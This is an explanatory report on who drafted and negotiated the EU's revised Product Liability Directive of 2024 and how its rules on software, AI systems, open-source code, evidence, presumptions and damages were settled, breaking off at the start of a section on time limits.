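# Who shaped the revised EU Product Liability Directive covering software and AI

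## How the directive was made and who held which role

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive) is the European Union's law on compensation for people harmed by defective products. It replaces Council Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive), the EU's first product liability law. Under the 2024 Directive, manufacturers of software, including AI systems, are liable for harm caused by defects even if they were not at fault. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the directive on 28 September 2022. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a text in December 2023 and adopted it in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

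The Commission presented a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, on the same day. It covered fault-based claims, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Presenting the two together has caused confusion about who was responsible for the product law. Many accounts credit Didier Reynders, then the justice commissioner, but Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, spoke for it when the negotiators reached their deal. The Commission's own documents mostly clarify who was responsible.

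### Liability without fault, and the trouble with software

A person who sues for compensation under ordinary national law usually has to prove that the defendant was at fault, most often through carelessness. This is hard with factory-made goods because the injured person did not see how they were made. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), the difficulty grew as production became more complex during the twentieth century. The 1985 Directive therefore removed the need to prove fault, a rule known as strict or no-fault liability. The claimant still had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. For example, if a washing machine leaks and ruins a floor, its owner has to show that the machine lacked the safety people may expect and that the leak ruined the floor, but not who made the mistake.

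The rule did not apply to service providers, and it covered property damage only above €500. Producers escaped liability if they proved that the defect had probably appeared after they put the product into circulation, or that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed it (the development-risk defence). Claimants had three years to sue once they had identified the damage, the defect and the producer, and they lost their claim ten years after the product went into circulation.

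Nearly every part of the 1985 directive was hard to apply to software. It defined a product as any movable item, plus electricity, and it was unclear whether code counted. The European Commission's *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and circular economy* (2021), a planning paper of the kind officials publish before drafting a law, describes the difficulties at length.

Under the 1985 directive, liability depended on whether the product was defective when it entered circulation. That test works for a product like a hair dryer, but a program changes with every update, and an AI system may go on learning in use, so the flaw that hurts someone may not have existed on the day of sale. The producer could then argue that the defect arose later. Even where the flaw had existed from the start, the European Commission doubted whether the unpredictable output of a learning system was legally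 a "defect", and it noted that the development-risk defence might excuse the producer anyway. It was also unclear whether a security hole counted as a defect. Someone injured by an opaque system would have to prove what went wrong inside it, often with little technical information.

### How a directive becomes law

A directive sets rules that each member state must enact in its own legislation, which is called transposition. The Commission drafts the proposal, then Parliament and the Council each adopt a position, called the negotiating mandate. In Parliament, a committee handles this under a rapporteur, the member who leads on the file, and the political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate for them. In the Council, officials from the national ministries review the text in a working party, and Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, approves the mandate. The government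 that holds the Council presidency, which rotates every six months, negotiates for all 27 member states.

Parliament and the Council negotiate in trilogues, closed meetings in which the Commission also takes part. The negotiators work from a four-column table. The 113-page table that the European Parliament (2023) published for the trilogue of 23 October 2023 has columns for the Commission's proposal, Parliament's mandate, the Council's mandate and the draft agreement.

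A trilogue deal is informal, so the institutions use a standard procedure to commit both sides to it. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note to the member states' ambassadors in Coreper, sets out the procedure for this directive. Coreper confirms the compromise text, and its chair writes to Parliament's committees promising that the Council will approve the text if Parliament adopts exactly that wording, apart from revision by the lawyers who check the language versions. After that, either side could reopen the substance only by breaking the deal. The drafting and bargaining of 2022 and 2023 therefore shaped the directive much more than the votes of 2024.

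### Preparation from 2018 to 2022

The European Commission evaluated the 1985 Directive in 2018 and found it effective on the whole. It later summarised the weaknesses as old definitions that were hard to apply to digital and refurbished goods, a burden of proof that was heavy for complex products, and rules that kept too many claims out of court. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, convened by the Commission, examined the digital problems further in a 2019 report. A white paper on AI and a report on liability followed in February 2020.

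Parliament's resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI focused on operators, the people and firms who run an AI system and have some control over its risks, rather than on those who make it. According to the European Commission, Parliament envisaged strict liability for operators of the riskier systems. Operators of other systems would face fault-based claims, but they would have to disprove fault. The Commission kept both ideas on its list of options in 2021 but put neither into the product proposal, which covers those who make and supply products. The resolution probably did more to push liability up the agenda than to shape the directive.

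The Commission then held a public consultation from October 2021 to January 2022, which drew 291 responses. Individual EU citizens sent 122, companies and business associations sent 110, and consumer organisations and non-governmental groups sent 26. An outside contractor interviewed 80 more stakeholders. Industry was sceptical of any fundamental revision and preferred guidelines, while consumer and patient groups wanted the burden of proof reversed.

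Only seven member states expressed a view at a workshop for national ministries on 1 February 2022, eight months before the proposal. All seven favoured bringing software into the law, though the European Commission noted that they were vague about which software. They disagreed about the burden of proof, with two large states urging caution and two small ones wanting it reversed in some cases. The Commission did not name the states.

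### Which commissioner led which proposal

In June 2021 the two liability projects were still a single initiative, but the Commission had already divided the work between two departments. Its planning paper lists the responsible departments as "GROW H2 (product liability) – JUST A2 (liability for AI)". GROW, the Directorate-General for Internal Market, Industry, Entrepreneurship and SMEs, was in Breton's portfolio, and JUST, the justice department, was in Reynders's.

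The procedural annex to the European Commission's impact assessment of 28 September 2022 lists GROW as the lead department for the revised Product Liability Directive. The Secretariat-General, which coordinates the Commission's work, chaired a steering group of fourteen services, including the justice department.

The press release of that day, as published by IEU Monitoring (2022), mostly fits the same division. Breton speaks about the Product Liability Directive, which he calls "a cornerstone of the internal market". But Věra Jourová, vice-president for values and transparency, speaks specifically about the AI proposal. Reynders speaks about "modern liability rules" in general, which covers both texts, and gives drones and AI-run deliveries as examples.

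Breton's department led the product file. The evidence that Reynders's department led the AI Liability Directive is slightly weaker because it rests on the 2021 allocation, but nothing in the 2022 documents contradicts it. Reynders probably gets the credit for both because he was one of the public faces of the package at its launch, and because the product proposal became a justice file once it reached the Council. EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2022/0302/COD*, the official record, shows that it went to the justice and home affairs ministers and to the Working Party on Civil Law Matters.

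Reynders also had some role. The Commission gave the two proposals similar tools for obtaining and presuming evidence, and deliberately used similar wording, so the two departments must have coordinated their drafts. But Breton claimed credit for the deal reached in December 2023. In a statement in EU Reporter's *The Commission welcomes the provisional agreement on updating EU product liability rules*, he called it "another milestone in our efforts to organise the digital space" and tied it to the agreement a week earlier on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

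### Parliament's negotiators

Parliament gave the file jointly to two committees, each with its own co-rapporteur. Vlad-Marius Botoș, a Romanian member of the liberal Renew group, led for the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection. Pascal Arimont, a Belgian member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), led for the Committee on Legal Affairs.

Arimont's and Botoș's public statements are cautious and hard to tell apart, so the texts they negotiated are better evidence of what they wanted. Arimont wanted a balance between an effective instrument for victims and the legal certainty that businesses "deserve in a fast-changing market", and used almost the same sentence after the committee vote in October 2023 and after the deal in December. Botoș, in the European Parliament's *Deal to better protect consumers from damages caused by defective products*, called the revision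 "long awaited" and said that all citizens should have the same rights when new products harm them, but that lawmakers had to proceed carefully to encourage innovation.

Nine shadow rapporteurs worked alongside them, as De Luca (2023), in *Revised Product Liability Directive*, lists:

| Political group | Shadow rapporteurs |
|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | Krzysztof Hetman (Poland) |
| S&D (centre-left) | Maria Manuel Leitão Marques (Portugal), René Repasi (Germany) |
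| Renew (liberal) | Karen Melchior (Denmark) |
| Greens/EFA | Marcel Kolaja (Czechia), Sergey Lagodinsky (Germany) |
| ECR (conservative) | Eugen Jurzyca (Slovakia), Kosma Złotowski (Poland) |
| The Left | Emmanuel Maurel (France) |

Some of the shadow rapporteurs proposed much blunter changes than the co-rapporteurs. Jurzyca wanted to exclude standalone software and "new innovative software" from the law, according to *Activities of Eugen JURZYCA related to 2022/0302(COD)* on Parltrack, a site that republishes Parliament's data. Parltrack's *Activities of René REPASI related to 2022/0302(COD)* lists an amendment by Repasi and Leitão Marques that would have stated that the law covers any kind of software, however the producer supplies it. Maurel proposed judging defects by the safety that consumers may expect, instead of the safety that "the public at large" may expect, as the Commission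 had written.

### The Council presidencies

Sweden chaired the Council in the first half of 2023, when the governments did most of the work on their own position. EUR-Lex lists discussions in February and March 2023, and on 14 June Coreper gave the Swedish presidency its mandate. Sweden's justice minister, Gunnar Strömmer, presented the mandate and said it would "increase consumer protection and guarantee a stable legal framework for companies", according to the Council's announcement, which appears as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Council adopts its negotiating mandate for a new EU law*.

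Spain took over the Council presidency in July 2023 and conducted the talks with Parliament. The public record of the deal does not name Spain's negotiators. The Council's announcement, in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Agreement between the Council and the European Parliament*, refers only to "negotiators from the Spanish presidency", whereas Parliament's release on the deal names and quotes both co-rapporteurs. Hungary held the presidency by the time of the final vote, and its justice minister, Bence Tuzson, called the rules "good news for consumers and producers" in CDE Almería's *EU brings product liability rules in line with digital age*.

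### The votes and the dates

Parliament's two committees adopted their mandate on 9 October 2023 by 33 votes to 2, with no abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs adopt their position*. Botoș credited the result to a text that included the points "dear to the various political groups". The full Parliament confirmed the decision to negotiate on 16 October. The first trilogue took place on 23 October, and the second produced a provisional agreement on 14 December, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council reach provisional agreement on product liability* reported. Negotiators took only 52 days to agree on a replacement for a law almost forty years old, which suggests that the two mandates were already close on most points, that staff settled a good deal between the meetings, or both.

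Coreper confirmed the text on 24 January 2024. Parliament's plenary approved it on 12 March by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions. Reluctance shows up mainly on the right. In the partial breakdown in Parltrack's *Liability for defective products*, one ECR member from each of eight countries, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, abstained. A Slovak ECR member, from Jurzyca's group and country, voted against.

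The justice ministers adopted the directive in Luxembourg on 10 October 2024. They needed only a qualified majority, so adoption alone does not prove that every government was in favour. The law is dated 23 October 2024 because, according to the Council of the EU's *Monthly Summary of Council Acts* (2025), a law of this type counts as adopted only once the presidents and secretaries-general of both institutions have signed it.

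The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, the twentieth day after the Official Journal published it on 18 November, as Article 23 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the entry in its legislative database, also gives 8 December. De Luca gives 9 December, the day the Commission announced the new rules. The Commission may have announced them that day because 8 December was a Sunday.

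A second one-day problem left a legal gap. The new directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 Directive continued to govern those placed on the market before that date. Read literally, neither covered a product placed on the market that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), dated 7 May 2026, closed the gap by changing the new directive's date to 8 December.

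## How software, AI and open-source code came to be covered

The Commission had settled the biggest question about software before Parliament or the Council amended the text. Article 4(1) of its proposal defined a product as any movable item and explicitly included software. Jurzyca's amendment to exclude standalone programs did not make it into Parliament's position, and the Council also kept software in the definition. The debate was about how far the rule should extend to cloud services, later updates, free and open-source code, and the smallest firms.

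On 7 December 2023, a week before the deal, the European Parliament and the Council were working from a four-column table that shows most of that argument. It labels many agreed passages with a "text origin", but the labels are a poor guide to who wrote what, and comparing the wording itself is safer. For example, a definition of "manufacturer" is labelled as Parliament's although its key phrase comes from the Council, and a sentence labelled as the Council's appears word for word in both mandates.

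Much of the detail is in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a rule by itself.

### Software, services and information

Parliament and the Council both added raw materials to the definition of a product. The Commission had mentioned only items built into other items, and Parliament added items "inter-connected with" other items. The final Article 4(1) includes both changes.

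The law covers products and generally leaves out services, so a company that runs a program on its own computers and sells access to it might claim to be providing a service. The article does not mention the cloud, but the Commission's recital 12 already ruled out this claim in general terms by treating software as a product however the supplier delivered it, including through "cloud technologies". The Council's and Parliament's mandates both added software supplied "through a software-as-a-service model", the industry's term for selling such access. The Council adopted its mandate about four months before Parliament, though it did not necessarily think of the phrase first. Only Parliament added access "through a communication network". Recital 13 of the final text, as ready for signature in September 2024, contains all of this wording. The additions probably changed little in substance,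 but they remove an argument that defendants would otherwise have tried.

The Council did more to define what the rule excludes. The Commission had excluded source code, the human-readable text of a program, as "pure information", and Parliament kept that sentence. The Council replaced it with the broader principle that information is not a product, so the law excludes the content of digital files, such as films or the text of e-books, as well as "mere source code". The final recital follows the Council's text almost exactly. On this view, software is different because it can cause damage "through its execution", so the law covers a program that overheats an oven but not an e-book with a dangerous recipe.

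Digital manufacturing files, which steer machines such as 3D printers, count as products. The Council added the example in recital 16 of a faulty design file that leads to a harmful printed object. Parliament had wanted files released under open licences to be treated like open-source software. The final recital has a similar effect because it covers the design file only if someone develops or supplies it commercially.

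The model behind a chatbot is software, but a wrong answer about a drug dose looks a lot like information, which the directive does not cover. Recital 13 does not settle whether a harmful answer counts as a defect in the software, and courts will probably have to decide.

### AI companies as manufacturers

The final directive covers AI companies, although its articles never mention AI. Article 4(10) counts anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces" a product as its manufacturer, and recital 13 applies this to AI system providers as the AI Act defines them. Broadly, a provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Commission wrote this rule and both mandates kept it.

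Parliament wanted to go further and name deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, when they substantially modify software, but the final recital leaves them out. Article 8(2) still covers some of them, because it treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, as a manufacturer. A company that retrains a diagnostic system for a new purpose and sells the result might therefore count as a manufacturer, but a hospital that only uses the system normally would not.

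The Council contributed wording that makes a company liable as a manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its name or trademark on a product. This would cover a firm that sells another developer's AI system under its own brand.

Parliament also proposed a recital to reassure individual programmers that employees who work on a product without controlling its manufacture or sale are not manufacturers. The final directive left it out, although nothing in the final definition of a manufacturer suggests that the negotiators wanted to make employees liable.

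### How "manufacturer's control" extends liability after sale

Article 11(1)(c) keeps the 1985 Directive's defence that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. But the maker of a connected heater can change how the heater behaves years after selling it, so the Commission's proposal already limited the defence.

Under the final law, a court has to look first at what made the product defective. Article 11(2) lists four causes:

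- a related service, meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions;
- software, including updates and upgrades;
- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe;
- a substantial modification of the product.

If one of these caused the defect, the court asks whether it was within the "manufacturer's control". If it was, the manufacturer cannot argue in its defence that the defect arose after the sale. The Commission wrote the first three causes, and the Council added the fourth to close what its negotiators called a loophole. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the claim, under rules that the negotiators settled separately.

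So a great deal depends on what "control" means, and here the texts differ:

| Text | When the manufacturer has control |
|---|---|
| Commission, Article 4(5) | It authorises a third party to add or supply a component or update, or authorises a modification |
| Parliament, Article 4(5) and recital 15a | It does these things itself, or explicitly authorises or consents to them; after sale, control lasts in so far as it decides to supply or authorise updates |
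| Council, Article 4(5) and recitals 15a and 15b | It does, authorises or consents to these things, or has the ability to supply updates |
| Final law, Article 4(5) and recitals 18 and 19 | The same as the Council's text |

The most important drafting choice in the software rules may be that a maker's control depends on whether it is able to supply updates, rather than on whether it decides to. Suppose researchers find a security hole in the heater three years after its sale, and its maker does nothing. Under Parliament's wording, the maker could have argued that it no longer had control because it had decided not to supply updates. The rule on missing updates would then have been weakest against the companies that ignored the problem. Under the Council's wording, the maker has control because it could have sent a fix. The negotiators had marked that wording as agreed by 7 December. They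 later dropped the word "technical" from the Council's recital on the "technical ability" to supply updates, which leaves a little less room to argue about what counts as being able to supply them.

Parliament also wanted liability for software and missing updates to last only for the "reasonably expected lifespan" of the product. The Council worried that this might shorten the period in which people could claim, and the Commission thought it would leave the extent of liability uncertain. The article no longer contains the limit, but recital 30 includes expected lifespan among the things a court considers when deciding how much safety people may expect.

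Manufacturers did get some protection. Recital 51 includes the Council's statement that the directive creates no duty to provide updates. A missing update matters only if it leaves the product defective and someone suffers damage. The manufacturer is also not liable under this rule if it supplied the fix and the owner failed to install it. Parliament wanted to qualify this for owners who lacked the technical skill to install it, but the final text omits that qualification. But Parliament also wanted the articles to let courts reduce compensation when the injured person had not installed an update. The Commission suggested leaving the assessment to courts and clarifying the point in a recital, and recital 55 now limits the reduction to people who were negligent.

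A manufacturer may have no say over which third-party software its customers connect to its product. The Commission's draft treated a digital service as within the manufacturer's control even if the manufacturer only recommended it. The Council reversed this. According to recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a service by recommending a brand or making a connection technically possible, but it does by presenting the service as part of its product. The Council's example is a smart television advertised with a video app that the buyer has to download from another company. If a defect in the app causes damage, the television manufacturer is liable alongside the app's manufacturer.

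The Council also wanted to exclude electronic communications services from the definition of related services. It accepted the Commission's definition in return for a recital on internet access. Recital 17 now excludes internet access services, but a product that becomes dangerous when its connection drops may still be defective.

### Systems that keep learning

The Commission listed a product's ability to keep learning among the circumstances courts consider when judging whether it is defective. Parliament wanted to add the ability to "acquire new features or knowledge". Article 7(2)(c) now refers to learning and new features, but not to knowledge.

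The Council's addition in recital 32 is stronger. A manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" is responsible for the harm that behaviour causes. This responds to the Commission's 2021 doubts about unpredictable output. The developer of such a system can hardly defend itself by saying the behaviour was unexpected, although the recital does not make every unexpected output a defect.

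The Council also dealt with AI systems that change so much that they legally become a different product. Under recital 40, a system may be substantially modified by its own continuous learning, and the law then treats it as newly supplied on the date of the change. The relevant product safety rules determine whether a modification is substantial. If they set no threshold, Article 4(18) requires that the modification change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also create a new hazard, alter the existing one or increase the risk. Routine learning will often not meet this test.

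The negotiators compromised on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The Commission and the Council would have let a court find a product defective because of any such vulnerability that made it unsafe. Parliament's recital 23 required a breach of legal cybersecurity requirements. The final recital 32 gives such a breach only as an example, so a product that meets every such requirement may still be defective.

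### Free and open-source code

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use, change and pass on. Volunteers write some of it and companies pay for much of the rest, which makes it hard to say who should be held responsible when it fails.

The Commission addressed open-source software only in a recital, which excluded software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". The Council kept that approach. In their report of 12 October 2023, the European Parliament's committees removed the commercial-activity wording from the recital and put an exclusion in the articles. Their new Article 2(1a) excluded all open-source software unless the supplier asked for payment, or for personal data that it used for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

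Parliament's test was more favourable to companies that give code away for business reasons. A firm that published a free program in the hope of selling consulting to its users, and took no data from them, would have had a good case for exemption under Parliament's article. Its case is weaker if the test is whether it acted commercially.

The compromise came from the Commission. The final law puts the open-source exclusion in an article, Article 2(2), as Parliament wanted, but uses the Commission's original test. Recital 14 also includes some of the reassurances Parliament sought. Contributing to open-source software or posting it on an open repository does not count as supplying it on the market, unless done in the course of a commercial activity. The recital adds that supply by non-profit organisations is, in principle, not commercial. No negotiating mandate contained that sentence, although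 Parliament had proposed a similar one about charities and hobbyists.

In 2023, open-source foundations were objecting to the same "commercial activity" test in the draft Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. They feared it would cover projects that accept donations or rely on paid developers. Parliament's changes to the liability directive would have addressed much of that concern. The changes are consistent with lobbying, but the negotiating texts do not show where members of Parliament got their wording.

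Both mandates contained the same rule on free code inside commercial products. If a manufacturer builds a volunteer's image-processing code into a medical scanner and a flaw in the code injures a patient, the manufacturer is liable under recital 15. The volunteer is not, because the volunteer never placed a product on the market. The manufacturer also cannot use the directive to recover the money from the volunteer, because Article 14 allows it to pursue only others who are liable under the directive.

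### The exemption for small software firms

Parliament's biggest concession to industry was Article 10(1)(aa) of its mandate, which would have exempted a software manufacturer from liability if it was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market and another company was liable for the same damage. Under the EU's standard definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Parliament also counted partner and linked companies, so a large group could not use a small subsidiary to avoid liability.

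Under the exemption, an injured person would still have had a company to sue, but that company might not have been able to pay. If the manufacturer of the finished product had gone bankrupt, it might still have counted as liable, leaving the small software firm exempt. The exemption would not have helped a small developer selling its own app directly to consumers, since usually no other company would be liable.

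The Council had no equivalent, and the negotiators still marked the point as unresolved on 7 December. The table from that date contains an "informal suggestion" from the Commission to apply the protection between the companies instead of to the injured person's claim. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the suggestion almost unchanged as Article 12(2). Under that article, a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product, and pays compensation because the software was defective, cannot recover the money from that firm if it has waived that right by contract.

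This is much less than the exemption Parliament asked for, although the final text keeps Parliament's definition of a small firm. The injured person can still sue the small firm for the full amount, and recital 54 makes clear that no contract between companies can change that. The firm also has to persuade a customer, often a larger company, to sign the waiver. According to the same recital, companies in some member states already used such agreements, so the article mainly guarantees that they are allowed.

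### CCIA and "essential" software

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, wanted liability to depend on how "essential" software is to a product. Parliament used similar language in its recital 12, describing the risk of damage as proportionate to how far software is "essential to the functioning" of the product it is part of.

The resemblance does not show who influenced whom. Parliament's committees adopted the wording on 9 October 2023, so a CCIA proposal could have inspired it only if it came before that date. A later proposal would have supported language that members had already chosen. Members could also draw on the Commission's own definition of a related service. The same sentence of the recital includes a test taken from that definition, which is whether the software's absence would prevent the product from performing its functions.

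The final recital 13 omits Parliament's "essential" test and its instruction to consider the software producer's original intent when a low-risk program ends up in a product that people expect to be especially safe. Parliament's version would have given little protection anyway, because it described risk in a recital and did not make "essential" software a condition of liability in the articles. Suppliers of software components do have a narrower defence in Article 11(1)(f), which the Commission had proposed from the start. They are not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions.

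BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, had called for software to count as a product before the Commission made its proposal. The first draft included this, so BEUC had less to fight for on this part of the law.

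## How Parliament and Council settled proof, damages and time limits

By late November 2023 the Spanish presidency and Parliament had settled many of the definitions. Most of the open questions concerned what an injured person has to prove, which losses count, and how long liability lasts. The presidency's 28 November note to national delegations in the Council lists the three hardest points: easing the burden of proof in difficult cases, Parliament's exemption for small software firms, and national exceptions to the development-risk defence. The presidency called the small-firm exemption a "no go", and it was reduced to the contract rule in Article 12(2).

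The same note shows what the presidency might trade. It asked governments whether, as a last resort and in exchange for other points, they could be flexible on four lesser matters:

- taking online platforms out of the definition of an economic operator;
- official guidance for consumers;
- compensation schemes for victims who have nobody to sue;
- a right for a company that has paid compensation to recover money from others who are liable.

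Parliament got something on all four, though the guidance was put in a recital and the other liable companies' duty to contribute depends on national law. The Council got most of what it wanted on the three difficult points. This looks like a trade, but the presidency did not record which concessions were made in return for which.

### Getting evidence from the manufacturer

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability* (2024), in the version prepared for signature, lets a claimant demand relevant evidence from the defendant under Article 9. The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The defendant may have to create new documents by compiling what it already holds. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate.

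The Council made the duty to disclose firmer. The Commission's proposal required only that courts be able to order disclosure, and Parliament's text said they "may order" it. The Council wrote that the defendant "is required to disclose", and the final directive kept that wording.

Parliament won defendants the right to request a claimant's evidence if they show that they need it to fight the claim. A boiler manufacturer, for example, might ask for the owner's maintenance records. The two duties are still unequal. If the manufacturer withholds evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, but the directive leaves any penalty for claimants to national law.

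Parliament also wanted evidence in a form that the other side could easily understand. This matters with software, because a defendant could comply by handing over a huge log file that nobody outside the company can read. The Council worried about the burden on companies, so in the presidency's note of 7 December it proposed a compromise in which a court could order a readable presentation at the claimant's request if the cost and effort were proportionate. The final article lets either side make that request.

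Companies got safeguards too. Courts can protect trade secrets after a case ends as well as during it, which was Parliament's addition. Under Recital 42, courts should prevent "non-specific searches", which also concerned Parliament, and protect confidential exchanges between lawyers and clients.

### What the court presumes

The burden of proof stays with the claimant, but Article 10 contains five rebuttable presumptions, which are facts the court assumes in the claimant's favour unless the defendant disproves them.

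| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | What changed in the negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Very little: all three institutions had this rule |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Parliament's reference to rules that merely "reduce" the risk dropped out |
| The product obviously malfunctions | Defect | The Council's "reasonably foreseeable use" replaced the Commission's "normal use" |
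| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Parliament's addition about products from the same production series stayed out of the article |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | The Council defeated Parliament's lower standard |

The rule on safety requirements also covers products that cannot record information about their own operation when the law requires them to. Otherwise, a manufacturer could benefit from having no logs.

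A product is presumed defective if an obvious malfunction causes the damage. The standard example is a glass bottle that explodes in someone's hand. Parliament wanted to limit this presumption to use as the manufacturer intended, which would have excluded much ordinary carelessness. The Council's version covers any reasonably foreseeable use. In return, under recital 46, such use must result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

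Parliament's idea about production series survived in another form in Recital 30, which allows a court to find a product defective without examining it if another product from the same series has already proved defective. The Commission had proposed this from the start. The recital could matter a great deal for software, where every copy of a version may contain the same flaw, although courts will have to decide what a "series" of software is.

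### Likely or merely possible

The fifth presumption matters most for AI and took the longest to settle. It applies when the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence.

The Commission would have required the claimant to show that the product contributed to the damage and also that the product was likely defective, that the defect likely caused the damage, or both. Parliament lowered the standard from "likely" to "possible". The Council kept "likely" but removed the requirement to show that the product contributed to the damage.

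The comments in the Council of the EU's four-column table of 7 December, a week before the deal, show the disagreement. The governments argued that Parliament's wording would require a defendant to prove that something was impossible, which amounted to reversing the burden of proof. Parliament replied that the claimant would still need relevant evidence. The Commission preferred the Council's text.

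The Council had the stronger position, because almost any complex product could have contributed to an injury, and a manufacturer can rarely rule that out. But the Council's standard is a little circular, since a person who cannot prove a defect because the system is too complex must still show that a defect is likely. The presumption helps most where national courts normally demand a high degree of probability. It may add very little in countries where civil claimants already win by showing that their account is more likely than not.

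The final text is still better for claimants than the Commission's proposal. They no longer have to show separately that the product contributed to the damage. Their difficulties in proving the case also no longer have to come from technical or scientific complexity, because the Council added "in particular" before that phrase. Claimants must argue that these difficulties exist but do not have to prove them. Under Recital 48, for example, a claimant in a case about an AI system need not explain how the system works or why that makes the causal link hard to establish.

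The defendant can contest all of this. In the Commission's and Parliament's versions, the article included a right to dispute the claimant's difficulties. The Council removed that right from the article because national procedure already provided for it, and it now appears in the recital. The article still includes the general right to rebut every presumption.

### Litigation costs against easier proof

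The business groups BusinessEurope (national business federations), MedTech Europe (medical device makers) and AmCham EU (American companies in Europe) objected to this part of the directive, warning that it would raise litigation and insurance costs. Consumer groups argued that unless proof was made easier, many people would be unable to use their right to compensation.

Parliament's mandate cited figures useful to both sides. Problems in proving the defect or its link to the damage accounted for 53% of rejected claims, which supports the consumer groups. But about 60% of claims between 2000 and 2016 succeeded, which suggests that claimants could often win under the old rules. If both figures describe the same set of claims, roughly one claim in five failed because of those problems. Neither figure includes people who never sued because they expected to lose, and most of the cases predate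 the AI products that the new rules are meant to cover. The negotiators left both figures out of the final recitals.

The industry's prediction is plausible, since easier proof should lead to more claims. But more claims harm society only if many of them are bad, and the "likely" standard and the plausibility test for disclosure should stop some of the weakest. The prediction can be checked against the Commission's first evaluation, due in late 2030, six years after the directive entered into force. Parliament wanted the Commission to report on companies' costs and the availability of insurance, and Article 20 requires the evaluation to cover costs, benefits and insurance.

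Lobbying is hard to trace in the texts, as the drafting on medical devices shows. The Commission's recital gave "an innovative medical device" as an example of a complex product, which invites courts to use the fifth presumption against MedTech Europe's members. Parliament deleted the example and told courts to consider expert advice. The deletion may have been a concession to the industry, but the final recital 48 restores the example.

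### Injuries, mental harm and excluded losses

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The 1985 Directive's €500 threshold for property damage no longer applies. The law still excludes property used only for work, the defective product itself, and a product damaged by its own defective component.

All three institutions accepted that personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. Parliament wanted to limit this to serious harm that could not be resolved without treatment and was certified by a court-appointed expert. The Council's mandate had no such limits, but by 6 December the presidency had enough support from governments for a recital requiring an independent expert and harm that affected the person's general health. In its note of that date, the Council asked governments whether they could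 also accept Parliament's condition that the harm "requires therapy or medical treatment".

The compromise text that the Council of the EU circulated in January 2024 is less strict. A medical professional must certify the harm but need not be independent, and it is enough that the harm "could require" treatment. These conditions appear only in recital 21. The article itself requires only medical recognition, so a claimant has some room to argue.

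The question of non-material losses, such as pain and suffering, was mainly about how to structure the directive. The Commission defined damage as material loss and left other losses to national law. The Council included non-material losses in the right to compensation to the extent that national law allows, and Article 6(2) follows this approach. A person burned by a defective heater can therefore claim for pain under the directive in one country and perhaps not in another.

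The Council also set the clearest limit on which damage can be compensated. Under a recital in its mandate, pure economic loss (financial loss without injury or damage to property or data), privacy infringements and discrimination could not trigger liability by themselves. Recital 24 of the final directive keeps this exclusion, and Article 6(1) makes it binding by allowing compensation for "only" the listed types of damage.

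This leaves out much of the harm that people associate with AI. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring program has no claim under this directive, nor does a shopkeeper who loses sales because a forecasting tool fails. The directive does not affect any claims they may have under other laws, but its strict liability would not apply to those claims.

### Parliament's €1,000 threshold for data

Parliament accepted compensation for lost data but wanted to limit it to destruction or irreversible corruption that caused a material loss of more than €1,000. It feared "litigation in an excessive number of cases". The Commission and the Council proposed no threshold.

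On 6 December, the presidency prepared a fallback that would let each government choose to limit compensation to losses above €500. Rules would then have differed between countries, although the law was intended to remove such differences. The presidency recognised this and told the other governments, "We would not want to be the ones putting this on the table." Parliament repeated its demand for €1,000 the next day.

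In the end there was no European or national threshold, but Parliament got a different limit. The Commission and the Council would have excluded only data used exclusively for professional purposes, whereas the final article excludes data used even partly for such purposes. The justification in Recital 22 uses Parliament's phrase about excessive litigation, so Parliament very probably gave up the threshold in exchange for the broader exclusion.

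Under the directive, a freelance designer who uses one laptop for both work and family life can claim for the laptop if a defective program destroys it, but not for a client file stored on it. The designer should still be able to claim for family photos on the same laptop if courts judge the data file by file.

The final text also dropped the word "irreversible", so the data do not have to be beyond recovery. People can claim the cost of paying a specialist to restore them, but a person with a free back-up has usually lost nothing that the directive covers.

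### From 15 years to 25

The directive keeps the 1985 Directive's two time limits. An injured person has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, whom to sue and why. The right to sue also ends ten years after the product's release, regardless of what the person knew. None of the institutions disputed the three-year limit.

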